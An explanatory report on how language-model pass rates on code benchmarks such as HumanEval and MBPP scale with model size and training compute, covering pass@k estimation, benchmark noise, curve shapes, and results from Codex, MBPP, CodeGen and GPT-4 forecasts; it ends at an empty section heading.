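# How code generation pass rates scale with language model size

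## How pass rates are measured, and what was known about scaling by 2020

A large language model writes a computer program as it writes any text, by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. To measure how well a model programs, researchers give it a set of short problems, run its programs against tests, and report the share that pass. Studies in 2021 and 2022 found that this pass rate rises by a roughly constant number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Later models scored far above what their size implied. Both findings can hold, because size can help when everything else stays fixed even if size alone doesn't predict a model's score. Both also depend on how researchers define the pass rate and how precisely they can measure it.

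### Two sets of problems

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, together with Codex, a family of models trained on public code. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its arguments and a docstring, which is a comment describing what the function does. The model writes the body, and unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, run the function on chosen inputs and check the outputs. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-hosting site, which contains solutions to many published exercises.

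Difficulty varies widely within one small benchmark. One problem is to sum the odd elements in even positions of a list. For the list [5, 8, 7, 1] the answer is 12, since Python counts positions from 0 and the even positions hold 5 and 7. The largest Codex model passed the tests on 17% of its attempts at this problem, compared with 90% for adding one to every element of a list and 0.5% for undoing a cyclic shuffle of letters.

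Google released its benchmark, Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), the same year. Crowdworkers with a basic knowledge of Python wrote its 974 tasks, each with a short description, a solution and three test cases (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021, *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*). One task is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. Its test cases are 73, which qualifies because it is one less than twice 37, and 70 and 23, which do not. The median solution is five lines long. Austin and colleagues used 500 tasks for testing, 374 for further training, 10 as worked examples for the prompt and the remaining 90 for validation.

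An MBPP prompt normally contains the problem's three test cases and a few solved examples, whereas HumanEval docstrings only sometimes include sample inputs and outputs. A pass rate on one benchmark therefore can't be converted into a pass rate on the other. The prompt alone can change the score considerably. Austin and colleagues' largest model solved 43% of the MBPP test problems with no solved examples in its prompt and 59% with two.

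Earlier work mostly scored a generated program by its resemblance to a reference solution. A common measure was BLEU, which comes from machine translation and counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Resemblance is a poor guide to whether code works. Renaming every variable in a correct program lowers its BLEU score without changing what the program does. Changing one "less than" to "less than or equal" may break the program but barely moves the score. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily among the largest Codex model's HumanEval samples. On MBPP, Austin and colleagues found little correlation between a task's average BLEU score and the share of samples that solved it. Tests can let a wrong program through if there are too few of them, but they do measure whether the program works, and programmers already use them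 to judge code.

### Pass@k

A model samples its tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different programs on different tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. Pass@1 is the single-try pass rate. One could measure pass@k by drawing k programs for each problem and counting the problems with a success, but Chen and colleagues point out that this gives noisy results. They draw a larger number n of samples, count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

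1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success. For k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n.

Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem, 2 succeed, and k is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three attempts, and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533. Using the observed success rate of 0.2 to calculate 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.488 gives an estimate that is too low on average, because it treats the three attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice.

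The shortcut is biased low, even though 0.488 is the right answer if the model's true success rate is 0.2. Bias concerns the average over many batches, and the number of successes changes from one batch of ten to the next. With a true rate of 0.2, the shortcut averages 0.451 and the estimator averages 0.488. A group of k independent attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, where p is the true rate. The estimator averages over all such groups in a batch, so its expected value is exactly 1 − (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues used 200 samples per problem for k up to 100, and *CodeGen* (2022), which introduced a later family of code models, adopted the same procedure.

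Pass@k has to be calculated for each problem before averaging across problems. The three HumanEval problems above have success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, so their mean pass@1 is 36%. Putting 36% into the formula for ten independent tries gives a pass@10 of 99%. The correct figure, the average of the three problems' separate pass@10 values, is 63%, because ten tries rarely solve the hardest problem. For the same reason, a model's pass@100 can't be calculated from its published pass@1 alone.

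Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the sampler draws each token. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token, so its samples are very similar. For example, a model might always solve half of the problems and never the others at low temperature, but solve every problem on 30% of tries at high temperature. Its pass@1 would be better at low temperature (50% against 30%), but its pass@100 would be better at high temperature (close to 100% against 50%), because only one of the 100 varied attempts has to succeed. In a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Austin and colleagues saw the same pattern in their largest model, where higher temperatures overtook lower ones within ten samples.

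For their main results, Austin and colleagues drew 80 samples per problem at a single temperature of 0.5. They reported both the share of problems that at least one sample solved, which is in effect pass@80, and the share of all samples that passed, which is pass@1. The two measures behave differently as models grow, so "the pass rate" on MBPP is ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

### How noisy a small benchmark is

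*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score as √(p(1 − p)/N) when a model tries each of N problems once and passes a share p. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points at a pass rate of 29% and 3.9 points at 50%. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured 50% is compatible with a true pass rate of roughly 42% to 58%. On the 500 test problems of MBPP, the standard error at 50% is 2.2 points.

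This error comes partly from chance in the model's samples and partly from chance in the choice of problems. Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the first part. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems, a case that Miller works through, unlimited sampling would cut the HumanEval error from 3.9 points to about 2.3. The error from the model's samples is manageable. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) puts its worst-case 95% margin for pass@k on all 974 MBPP problems at 1.4 to 2.0 points, depending on the setting, and recommends drawing two to four times k samples. Codex used 200 samples for pass@100, the minimum under that recommendation.

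A size curve compares models, and the difference between two scores is noisier than either score alone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates that two models near 50% on HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, if each model answers each problem once and the analyst treats the scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers the threshold to 8 points, since similar models tend to find the same problems hard. Also averaging over many samples per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points. These methods suit models of one family that differ only in size, but they require the results on every problem. A reader who has only the published averages faces a threshold of 8 to 11 points, so a small gap between neighbouring models on a curve is weak evidence of a real difference.

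### The loss law of 2020

Before anyone drew such curves for code, researchers had found a regular relation between size and a different quantity, the loss. A model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of unseen text. Lower is better. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out of the count the tables that turn tokens into numbers. They found that

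L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on how the text is split into tokens. This is a power law: multiplying the size by a fixed factor multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the size lowers the loss by 5%, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 16%.

The scaling law for loss holds only when the model has enough data and trains for long enough. With a fixed dataset, larger models run into diminishing returns. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that an eightfold increase in model size requires about five times as much data to avoid a penalty.

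The scaling law for loss does not determine how often programs pass their tests. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve performance on language tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes. In an artificial example, a solution has 50 tokens that must all be right, and each is right independently with the same probability. The program then succeeds 0.5% of the time if that probability is 90%, 8% if it is 95%, and 61% if it is 99%. Real tasks allow more variation, since many different programs pass and the choice of a variable name rarely matters. But the loss is an average over all tokens, including comments and boilerplate, so it can fall because the model gets better at predicting tokens that don't affect whether a program works.

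Results on other tasks left it unclear whether code pass rates would rise steadily or jump as models grew. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. It adds that loss generally improves smoothly even where accuracy jumps, though on a few tasks scores that give partial credit jumped too. Lukas Finnveden's 2020 post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models against loss on a logarithmic axis. Most of the trends looked reasonably straight, though arithmetic was one of the exceptions. Under Kaplan's law, the logarithm of loss falls linearly with the logarithm of size, so those trends would also look straight against the logarithm of size.

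### Three shapes for a curve

Later studies have described pass rates with three kinds of curve. The log-linear curve is

pass rate = a + b · log₁₀ N

which adds b points for every tenfold increase in size. Austin and colleagues used it for the share of MBPP problems that any sample solved. The sigmoid, in its usual logistic form, is

pass rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(log₁₀ N − m)))

where m is the logarithm of the size at which the model reaches 50% and s sets the steepness. It starts flat, climbs, and flattens again near 100%. Chen and colleagues described the Codex results as a sigmoid in the logarithm of size. The shape is common outside code too: Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found overall scores on two broad collections of language tasks consistent with an S-curve, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses logistic curves as the baseline that a new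 method has to beat.

The remaining shape is a power law in the logarithm of the pass rate:

−log(pass rate) = αN^(−β)

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used this form with training compute in place of N, and averaged the logarithm over problems instead of taking the logarithm of the average. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) gives an argument for the form. Suppose that one sequence of tokens accounts for nearly all correct answers, and that the loss on each of its tokens falls towards zero as a power law with the same exponent. The probability of the sequence is the product of the token probabilities, so the losses add up, and their sum is also a power law. This argument connects Kaplan's law to the 50-token example above, but its weak point is the assumption of a single correct sequence. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations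 of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) adds a constant to the right-hand side, which lets the pass rate level off below 100%, and lets all the fitted numbers vary with k. Plotted against the logarithm of size, the power-law form is also S-shaped, but it is asymmetric, and is steepest at a pass rate of 37% instead of the logistic curve's 50%.

The table compares the three when all pass through 50% at the same model size and rise there at a rate of 15 percentage points per tenfold increase in size. The numbers are illustrative and calculated only from the formulas.

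| Size relative to the model at 50% | Log-linear | Sigmoid | Power law in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | −10% | 8% | 2% |
| 1/1,000 | 5% | 14% | 8% |
| 1/100 | 20% | 23% | 19% |
| 1/10 | 35% | 35% | 34% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 65% | 65% | 64% |
| 100 | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 86% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 110% | 92% | 88% |

Within a factor of ten on either side of the middle, the straight line and the sigmoid differ by little more than a percentage point, well inside HumanEval's sampling error. Even at 1/100 and 100 times the middle size, they differ by about 3 percentage points. A study whose models score between 20% and 80% can therefore report a good straight-line fit without ruling out a sigmoid. The discussion under Finnveden's follow-up post, *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, shows both a line and a logistic curve through the same benchmark points.

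The straight line has to fail at the extremes, since any rising line crosses 0% and 100% at some finite size. In this example it reaches 100% at about 2,150 times the size of the model at 50%, and beyond that it predicts pass rates above 100%. This is a practical problem because reported scores fall near both extremes, where the shapes diverge. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites HumanEval pass@1 scores from 3.6% to 95.1%.

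Very low pass rates are also hard to measure. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average, 200 samples will contain no success 82% of the time, and the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI therefore fitted its power law only to problems that every model in the comparison had solved at least once, given a large number of samples.

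## The first curves: Codex, MBPP and CodeGen, 2021 to 2022

### Codex

Chen and colleagues trained Codex in eight sizes, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, drawn from 159 gigabytes of Python files from public GitHub repositories. Because the data was held fixed, this is the closest of the three early studies to a controlled test of size. The ratio of data to parameters also varied, so the smallest model had more than 8,000 training tokens per parameter and the largest about 8.

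| Codex model | pass@1 | Straight line through pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12M | 2.0% | 0.7% | 8.6% |
| 25M | 3.2% | 3.6% | 12.9% |
| 42M | 5.1% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| 85M | 8.2% | 8.4% | 22.4% |
| 300M | 13.2% | 13.4% | 36.3% |
| 679M | 16.2% | 16.6% | 41.0% |
| 2.5B | 21.4% | 21.8% | 59.5% |
| 12B | 28.8% | 28.0% | 72.3% |

Loss on unseen Python code fell as a power law in size, as Kaplan and colleagues had found for text. The fitted formula is

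L(N) = (N / 5.92×10⁷)^(−0.13)

with N counted as in Kaplan's law. A tenfold increase in size multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.13), or 0.74, which is a fall of 26%, against 16% in Kaplan's law for text. Between 12 million and 12 billion parameters the formula takes the loss from about 1.23 to 0.50. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises from 29% to 61%.

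The formula has no term for the amount of data, because the data never changed, and no floor below which the loss cannot fall. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, later varied both quantities, in 117 training runs with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and 2 to 128 billion tokens. Loss fell with size at every amount of data. One of their two fitted formulas is

L(N, D) = 0.2193 + 534.4/N^0.4853 + 76.07/D^0.2983

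where D is the number of training tokens. With D held at 100 billion, going from 300 million to 3 billion parameters lowers the loss by 9%. The two studies used different code and different tokens, so the 9% and the 26% are not directly comparable. But the later formula implies that the percentage gain from each further tenfold increase shrinks when the data stays fixed, and the Codex law has no such limit built in.

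A straight line against the logarithm of model size fits the eight pass@1 scores well, although Chen and colleagues called the pass-rate curve a sigmoid. The least-squares line in the table is this report's own fit to their published scores. It rises 9.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size and is within 1.3 points of every score. It gives about 19% at 1.3 billion parameters, the size of phi-1, a 2023 model that scored far higher. It reaches 50% at about 3 trillion parameters, more than 250 times the size of the largest Codex model.

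That last figure is an extrapolation, and the line doesn't fit perfectly even within the data. It lies below the scores at both ends and above all six in between, so the true curve bends slightly upwards, like the lower part of a sigmoid. The line also reaches zero at about 10 million parameters, just under the size of the smallest model. For pass@100, the same calculation gives a slope of 22 points per tenfold increase in parameters, and the line passes 100% at about 230 billion parameters.

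A plain logistic curve fits the pass@1 scores no better. On such a curve, the odds of success (the pass rate divided by the failure rate) grow by the same factor with every tenfold increase in model size. In the Codex scores, they grow by a factor of 5.7 per tenfold increase between 12 million and 85 million parameters, but only by 2.0 from there to 12 billion. For pass@100 the two factors are 3.7 and 2.8, which is closer to a logistic curve. A mixture of easy and hard problems could produce this pattern, since an average of many S-curves with different midpoints is flatter than any one of them and need not be logistic. "Sigmoid" is therefore best read as describing the general shape.

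When the prompt contained code with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after correct examples, even if the prompt also asked for correct code. This gap widened as the models grew. A larger model is better at continuing the text it is given, and the most likely continuation of buggy code may also be buggy.

### Different data at the same size

The Codex paper contains evidence that size alone does not determine the pass rate. A GPT model with 12 billion parameters and no special training on code solved none of the HumanEval problems in a single try, while Codex at the same size solved 28.8%. GPT-Neo and GPT-J scored between the two. Both are openly released models trained on the Pile, a mostly English text collection that is about 8% GitHub code. GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters scored 6.4% on pass@1 and 21.4% on pass@100, roughly the level of Codex with 85 million parameters,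 a model about 30 times smaller. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored 11.6% on pass@1, a little below the 300-million-parameter Codex.

GPT-Neo also improved with size, from 0.75% at 125 million parameters to 4.8% at 1.3 billion and 6.4% at 2.7 billion. Its curve starts lower than the Codex curve and rises about half as fast.

Chen and colleagues found that starting Codex's training from GPT-3 models did not improve the result, possibly because the code dataset was so large. They had expected it to help, since HumanEval prompts are partly in English. Training did converge faster from GPT-3, so they kept that starting point.

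They then raised pass rates again without adding parameters. Much of the Python on GitHub consists of scripts, configuration and class definitions, which differ greatly from HumanEval problems. The team gathered about 10,000 problems from programming-contest and interview-preparation sites and about 40,000 functions from open-source projects, recording the functions' inputs and outputs to build tests. They used the 12-billion-parameter Codex to generate 100 solutions to each problem and dropped the problems it never solved, which were probably ambiguous or too hard. They then trained Codex on the remaining problems, using fewer than 10 billion tokens, to produce Codex-S. At 12 billion parameters, Codex-S scored 37.7% on pass@1. Across sizes, it beat the Codex model of the same size by an average of 6.5 points on pass@1 and 15.1 points on pass@100.

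Chen and colleagues estimate that Codex would need 10 to 100 times as many parameters to match Codex-S. The average margins suggest a factor of about 10 or less. If the pass rate rises 9.1 points with each tenfold increase in size, a 6.5-point gain is equivalent to making the model about 5 times as large, and the largest model's 8.9-point gain is equivalent to making it nearly 10 times as large. Even so, a small amount of well-chosen data raised the pass rate as much as a several-fold increase in size would.

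### MBPP

Google's models were larger and were trained on much less code. Austin and colleagues tested models with 244 million to 137 billion parameters, trained on web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia. Pages that mixed code with text, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, made up 18.7 billion of the dataset's 2.81 trillion tokens, or 0.7%, and the team did not specifically include source files. They tested each model both with a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot) and after brief further training on 374 MBPP problems (fine-tuned).

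The share of MBPP problems solved by at least one of 80 samples rose linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching 59.6% for the largest few-shot model with no sign of levelling off. Fine-tuning raised the share by about 10 percentage points at most sizes, so the slope changed little.

The share of correct samples (pass@1) also rose with size, but less predictably. In a side experiment with results for three of the sizes, the team compared 100 original problems with versions edited by hand to remove ambiguities and faulty tests.

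| Model size | Solved by any sample, original | Correct samples, original | Solved by any sample, edited | Correct samples, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 35% | 4.5% | 45% | 7.4% |
| 68B | 48% | 8.0% | 61% | 13.0% |
| 137B | 63% | 20.8% | 79% | 31.9% |

The share of correct samples on the original problems rose by 3.6 points as model size increased more than eightfold, from 8 to 68 billion parameters. Doubling the size from there added 12.8 points. This jump also appears on the edited problems, so ambiguous wording does not explain it.

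The two measures respond to different kinds of progress. Suppose a model's success rate on some problem rises from 5% to 50%. The chance that at least one of 80 samples succeeds was already 98%, so the first measure barely moves, while the second gains 45 points on that problem. The first measure is most sensitive to problems a model can barely solve, and Austin and colleagues note that many of the solved problems had only one or two correct samples out of 80. The straight line therefore shows how many problems a model can solve at least once in 80 samples. It shows little about how reliably the model solves them, which matters more to someone who wants one working program.

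Even the smallest models wrote syntactically valid Python about 80% of the time. Syntax, type and runtime errors became rarer as the models grew, and over 63% of the largest model's failures were programs that ran but gave a wrong answer.

The 59.6% depended heavily on which solved examples were in the prompt. One set let the largest model solve 60% of the problems, but many other sets led to far lower scores. Counting a problem as solved if any of the sets worked raised the total to 66.4%. The 59.6% therefore reflects a favourable prompt, and a different prompt could have shifted the scores at every model size. The number of test cases shown hardly mattered, as showing three instead of one led to only three more solved problems.

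The second check was whether the tests were strict enough. One task asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. Every solution from the best model passed the three tests, even though the sampled programs deleted all occurrences, because no test string contained the character more than twice. To estimate how common this was, Austin and colleagues wrote harder tests for 50 problems. The model had solved 33 of them by the normal tests but only 29 by the harder ones, so about 12% of apparent solutions would fail. With only 33 cases, a 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 5% to 27%. If the proportion is similar at every model size, the curve is somewhat too high but has the right shape, though the team reported the estimate only for the largest model.

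The third is contamination. Austin and colleagues searched the training data for lines of code from the MBPP solutions and found that for 32 of the 974 problems (3.3%), more than half of the lines appeared together in some document. *MHPP* (2024) reports that a leakage-detection tool flagged 65.4% of the MBPP test problems, many of which appear on open websites such as GeeksforGeeks. A problem's being on the web does not show that Google's models trained on its solution, so the smaller figure is the better guide to the 2021 curve. The larger one is a reason to suspect contamination in later models, whose developers collected far more code from the web.

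### CodeGen

Erik Nijkamp, Bo Pang and colleagues at Salesforce Research varied both model size and training data. *CodeGen* describes models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, each trained in three successive stages. The first stage used the Pile. The second used about 119 billion tokens of code in six programming languages, 19 billion of them Python. The third used a further 72 billion tokens of Python alone. Testing all four models after each stage gives twelve pass@1 scores on each benchmark.

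| Training so far | Benchmark | 350M | 2.7B | 6.1B | 16.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly text | HumanEval | 2.1% | 6.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% |
| Mostly text | MBPP | 1.0% | 5.3% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| + six languages | HumanEval | 6.7% | 14.5% | 18.2% | 18.3% |
| + six languages | MBPP | 7.5% | 18.1% | 18.4% | 20.9% |
| + Python | HumanEval | 12.8% | 23.7% | 26.1% | 29.3% |
| + Python | MBPP | 14.6% | 27.3% | 32.5% | 35.3% |

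Scores rise with model size in every row and with each added training stage in every column. Between the smallest and largest models, HumanEval scores rise by 7 to 10 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the Codex slope. The 350-million-parameter model with all three training stages scores 12.8% on HumanEval, above the 10.4% of the text-trained model with 6.1 billion parameters, which is 17 times larger. A gap of 2.4 points on 164 problems would mean little alone, but the small model also leads on MBPP, by 14.6% to 8.2%. The published batch sizes and step counts imply about 325 billion training tokens for the small model and 700 billion for the larger one. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the small model used about a fortieth as much.

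The same batch sizes complicate comparisons along the rows. All models in a stage trained for the same number of steps, but each batch held 500,000 tokens for the smallest model, 1 million for the next and 2 million for the two largest. The 6.1-billion-parameter model therefore trained on four times as many tokens as the 350-million-parameter model. Only the 6.1- and 16.1-billion-parameter models trained on equal numbers of tokens.

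That is also the step at which the multilingual series almost stops improving, moving from 18.16% to 18.32% on HumanEval, a difference of a quarter of one problem. At its earlier pace, it would have gained about 4 points, which is about the smallest gain HumanEval can detect even with the most sensitive of Wang's methods. The series may therefore have improved normally, with the choice of problems hiding the gain. The other scores make this more likely, since pass@100 on HumanEval rose from 44.9% to 50.8% and pass@1 on MBPP rose from 18.4% to 20.9%.

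There is some evidence that the 16.1-billion-parameter multilingual model really was weak for its size. On the Salesforce team's own benchmark of 115 multi-step problems, it scored 26.3%, while the text-trained model it started from scored 30.3%. The team wrote that they lacked the compute to tune the training settings further, so a setting may have been poorly chosen.

The mixture of languages is another possible explanation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared training on 64 billion tokens of Python repeated twice with training on the same Python plus 64 billion tokens of another language. Five of the six other languages made the loss on Python 1% to 3% worse, and only Java improved it. Effects this small cannot explain much of the missing 4 points, and nothing in the result suggests that they would affect only the largest model. Yang and colleagues also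 found that Python gains more from added parameters and data than the other six languages they studied. This fits the large improvement in the third stage, but that stage added both more training and more Python, and the grid cannot separate their effects.

Contamination affects these scores more than it does Google's. For *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched the Pile for programs similar to the benchmark solutions in text or structure. They found matches for 3.6% of the MBPP test problems and 12.2% of HumanEval, even though OpenAI's team wrote HumanEval by hand. Without the matched problems, the HumanEval score of the largest text-trained CodeGen model fell from 14.6% to 8.3%. The model had solved 24 problems, including 12 of the 20 with a match. Some of the 20 are probably short, common functions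 that any model would find easy, so memorization need not explain all 12. But they also found that larger models tended to do better on problems with close matches in the training data, and concluded that size improves memorization along with generalization. Part of the rise in scores along a row may therefore come from recall.

### Three curves that do not share an axis

In every model family studied, larger models solved more problems, and where researchers changed the training data, pass rates shifted across model sizes. The curves from different studies are not directly comparable. The two benchmarks differ in their prompts, and the Codex and CodeGen teams chose the best temperature for each HumanEval measure, while Google used a single temperature. Salesforce sampled at a temperature of 0.8 on the edited version of MBPP, which Google had found 10 to 16 points easier on the any-sample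 measure.

Ignoring these differences makes CodeGen's smallest Python model look almost as good on MBPP as Google's largest model, which is 390 times its size. The CodeGen model scores 14.6%, and Google's got 16.8% of its samples right with three examples in the prompt. The scores are close partly because of the Python in CodeGen's training data and partly because of easier problems, but the published results don't show how much each contributes. Even the same model's scores on nominally the same benchmark can differ by several points. *MultiPL-E* (2022) reports 15.5% on MBPP for InCoder, another code model of that year, whose developers had reported 19.4%. The developers had prompted it with only the problem description and scored one completion per problem, whereas the later test added a function signature and used 200 samples. On the Codex line, a difference of 3.9 points corresponds to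 a factor of about 2.7 in model size.

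## Predicting pass rates from training compute and loss, 2023 to 2026

A model's size doesn't show how long it trained. Schaeffer and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of eight open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and tested each at up to eight points during its training. On a size axis, all the versions of one model sit at the same place, although their scores differ. Forecasters therefore moved to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which is roughly

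C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The largest Pythia model, with 300 billion training tokens, took about 2.16 × 10²² operations. Halfway through training it had the same size but had used half the compute.

### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pass rates on HumanEval before the model had finished training. It used the power law described earlier, with compute in place of size:

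−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

where E_P is the average over a set of problems P, and α and k are positive constants. (This k is an exponent, unrelated to the number of samples in pass@k.) The team fitted the curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then extended it to GPT-4.

Small errors in the exponent matter when extrapolating to a model with 1,000 times the compute. Suppose the largest of the small models has a geometric mean pass rate of 10%. The forecast for the larger model is 27% with an exponent of 0.08, 32% with 0.10, and 37% with 0.12. These exponents are illustrative, since OpenAI published neither constant.

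OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. The published plot covers only the third-easiest bucket, where GPT-4 landed very close to the curve. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other five were almost as good. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. One possible reason is that under the formula every pass rate approaches 100% as compute grows, while a vague docstring or a faulty test would keep some pass rates below that. The effect would be most visible on easy problems, where models have few other reasons to fail.

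OpenAI registered these forecasts in advance, using only information from before the training run, so nobody could adjust them to fit the result. But they concern a single model, and outsiders can't refit the curve without the smaller models' scores. The 15 excluded problems also make up 9% of the benchmark. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on the full HumanEval, but OpenAI published no forecast for that score.

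### Why the logarithm

The earlier example of a 50-token program extends to any number of steps n. If each step goes wrong independently with probability ε, then

pass rate = (1 − ε)^n

−log(pass rate) = −n log(1 − ε) ≈ nε

When the error per step, ε, is small, the negative log of the pass rate is roughly proportional to it. If ε falls as a power law in compute, so does the negative log, and the length of the program affects only the constant α. Halving ε from 2% to 1% roughly halves the negative log for both a five-step program and a fifty-step program, but the pass rate rises from 90% to 95% for the first and from 36% to 61% for the second.

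This argument is less restrictive than the one based on a single correct sequence of tokens, because many different pieces of code can carry out the same step. It is supported by a test in the Codex paper, for which Chen and colleagues made synthetic problems by chaining simple string operations, such as converting to lowercase or removing every third character. Each added operation cut the largest model's pass rate by a factor of roughly 2 to 3, adding about 0.7 to 1.1 to the negative log of the pass rate. Those factors imply that the model got each operation right only a third to a half of the time. At such high error rates, nε is a poor approximation of the negative log, but the contributions of the steps still add up. The test is evidence that errors multiply across steps, but because it used only one model, it can't show whether the error per step falls as a power law.

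If every problem had the same exponent and its own α, averaging the logs would give the same law with the average α. OpenAI notes that performance on a single problem sometimes gets worse with scale, but the total can still rise smoothly. Suppose 60 problems each go from never solved to always solved at some level of compute, with these jumps spread evenly over six tenfold increases. Each tenfold increase then adds ten problems, or 17 percentage points. Even if the larger model loses one old problem for every ten it gains, the total still rises by 15 points for each tenfold increase. The rise is smooth because the problems vary in difficulty. If most of them depended on the same skill, the total would jump too.

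Averaging logs gives hard problems a lot of weight. For the three HumanEval problems with success rates of 90%, 17% and 0.5%, the ordinary average was 36%, but the average of the logs corresponds to a pass rate of only 9%, and the hardest problem contributes about three-quarters of the sum of the logs. Doubling its success rate to 1% would noticeably improve OpenAI's measure but add less than 0.2 percentage points to the ordinary average. The two averages are closer within a bucket of similar problems, which is one advantage of sorting by difficulty.

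### A forecast that outsiders can check

A team at Apple tested the same kind of law with published data. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reported 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion training tokens, and released the losses and benchmark results. Their main data mixture was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematics. Two of their twelve benchmarks test code: HumanEval and LBPP, another set of programming problems, on which the models scored lower. The basic law is

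−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the pass rate averaged over all problems and α is now the exponent. Taking the log after averaging, as this law does, gives the benchmark score directly and allows for problems that no model solves. But an average of such curves is not exactly a curve of the same form, so the argument from steps no longer carries over neatly. Krajewski and colleagues present the law as empirical and leave its mechanism open.

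They fitted it to training runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and forecast runs up to 6.7 times larger, all with 20 training tokens per parameter. On HumanEval, the forecasts were off by 1.7 percentage points on average, or just under three of the 164 problems. On LBPP they were off by 1.5 points, but scores there were lower, so the relative error was larger (13%, against 5% on HumanEval). A more flexible curve that allows one bend was off by 2.9 points on HumanEval but only 0.7 on LBPP, so it is unclear from the code results which curve is better.

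The same compute can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. To cover both cases, Krajewski and colleagues use

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

with newly fitted constants. They held out the runs with the most compute and those with the highest ratio of tokens to parameters, 160 to 1, and the formula missed these by 1.8 points on average.

The Codex scores show why the data term, B/D^β, matters. The models were all trained on the same amount of data, so compute grew only with model size. The data term therefore stays constant while the size term shrinks, and pass rates should fall behind a pure power law as the models grow. Fitting the compute law to the six smallest models and extrapolating about 18-fold gives 37% for the largest, which scored 28.8%. A straight line through the same six scores gives 27%.

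Schaeffer and colleagues proved how the two laws are related. If a developer splits every compute budget between parameters and tokens in the best way, the law in N and D reduces to a law in C, with exponent αβ/(α + β). With exponents of 0.3 for size and 0.5 for data, for example, compute has an exponent of about 0.19. Keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed instead lowers it to 0.15 in the long run, half the smaller of the two. A curve against compute therefore describes a particular way of spending the compute. (The best ratio for code is a separate matter, which belongs with the later models.)

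For repeated sampling, Krajewski and colleagues fit

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C · log k

where k is once more the number of samples. The last term lets the benefit of extra samples depend on compute, and in their HumanEval results models with more compute gained more from each doubling of k, measured on the negative log. They fitted the formula to smaller runs with at most 32 samples, and it missed the remaining results by 2.8 points on average.

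These results depend on the training data. When the team trained models on C4, a collection of web text, scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance, although scores on several other benchmarks still followed the law. The team also found that forecasts are reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs by task.

### From loss to pass rate

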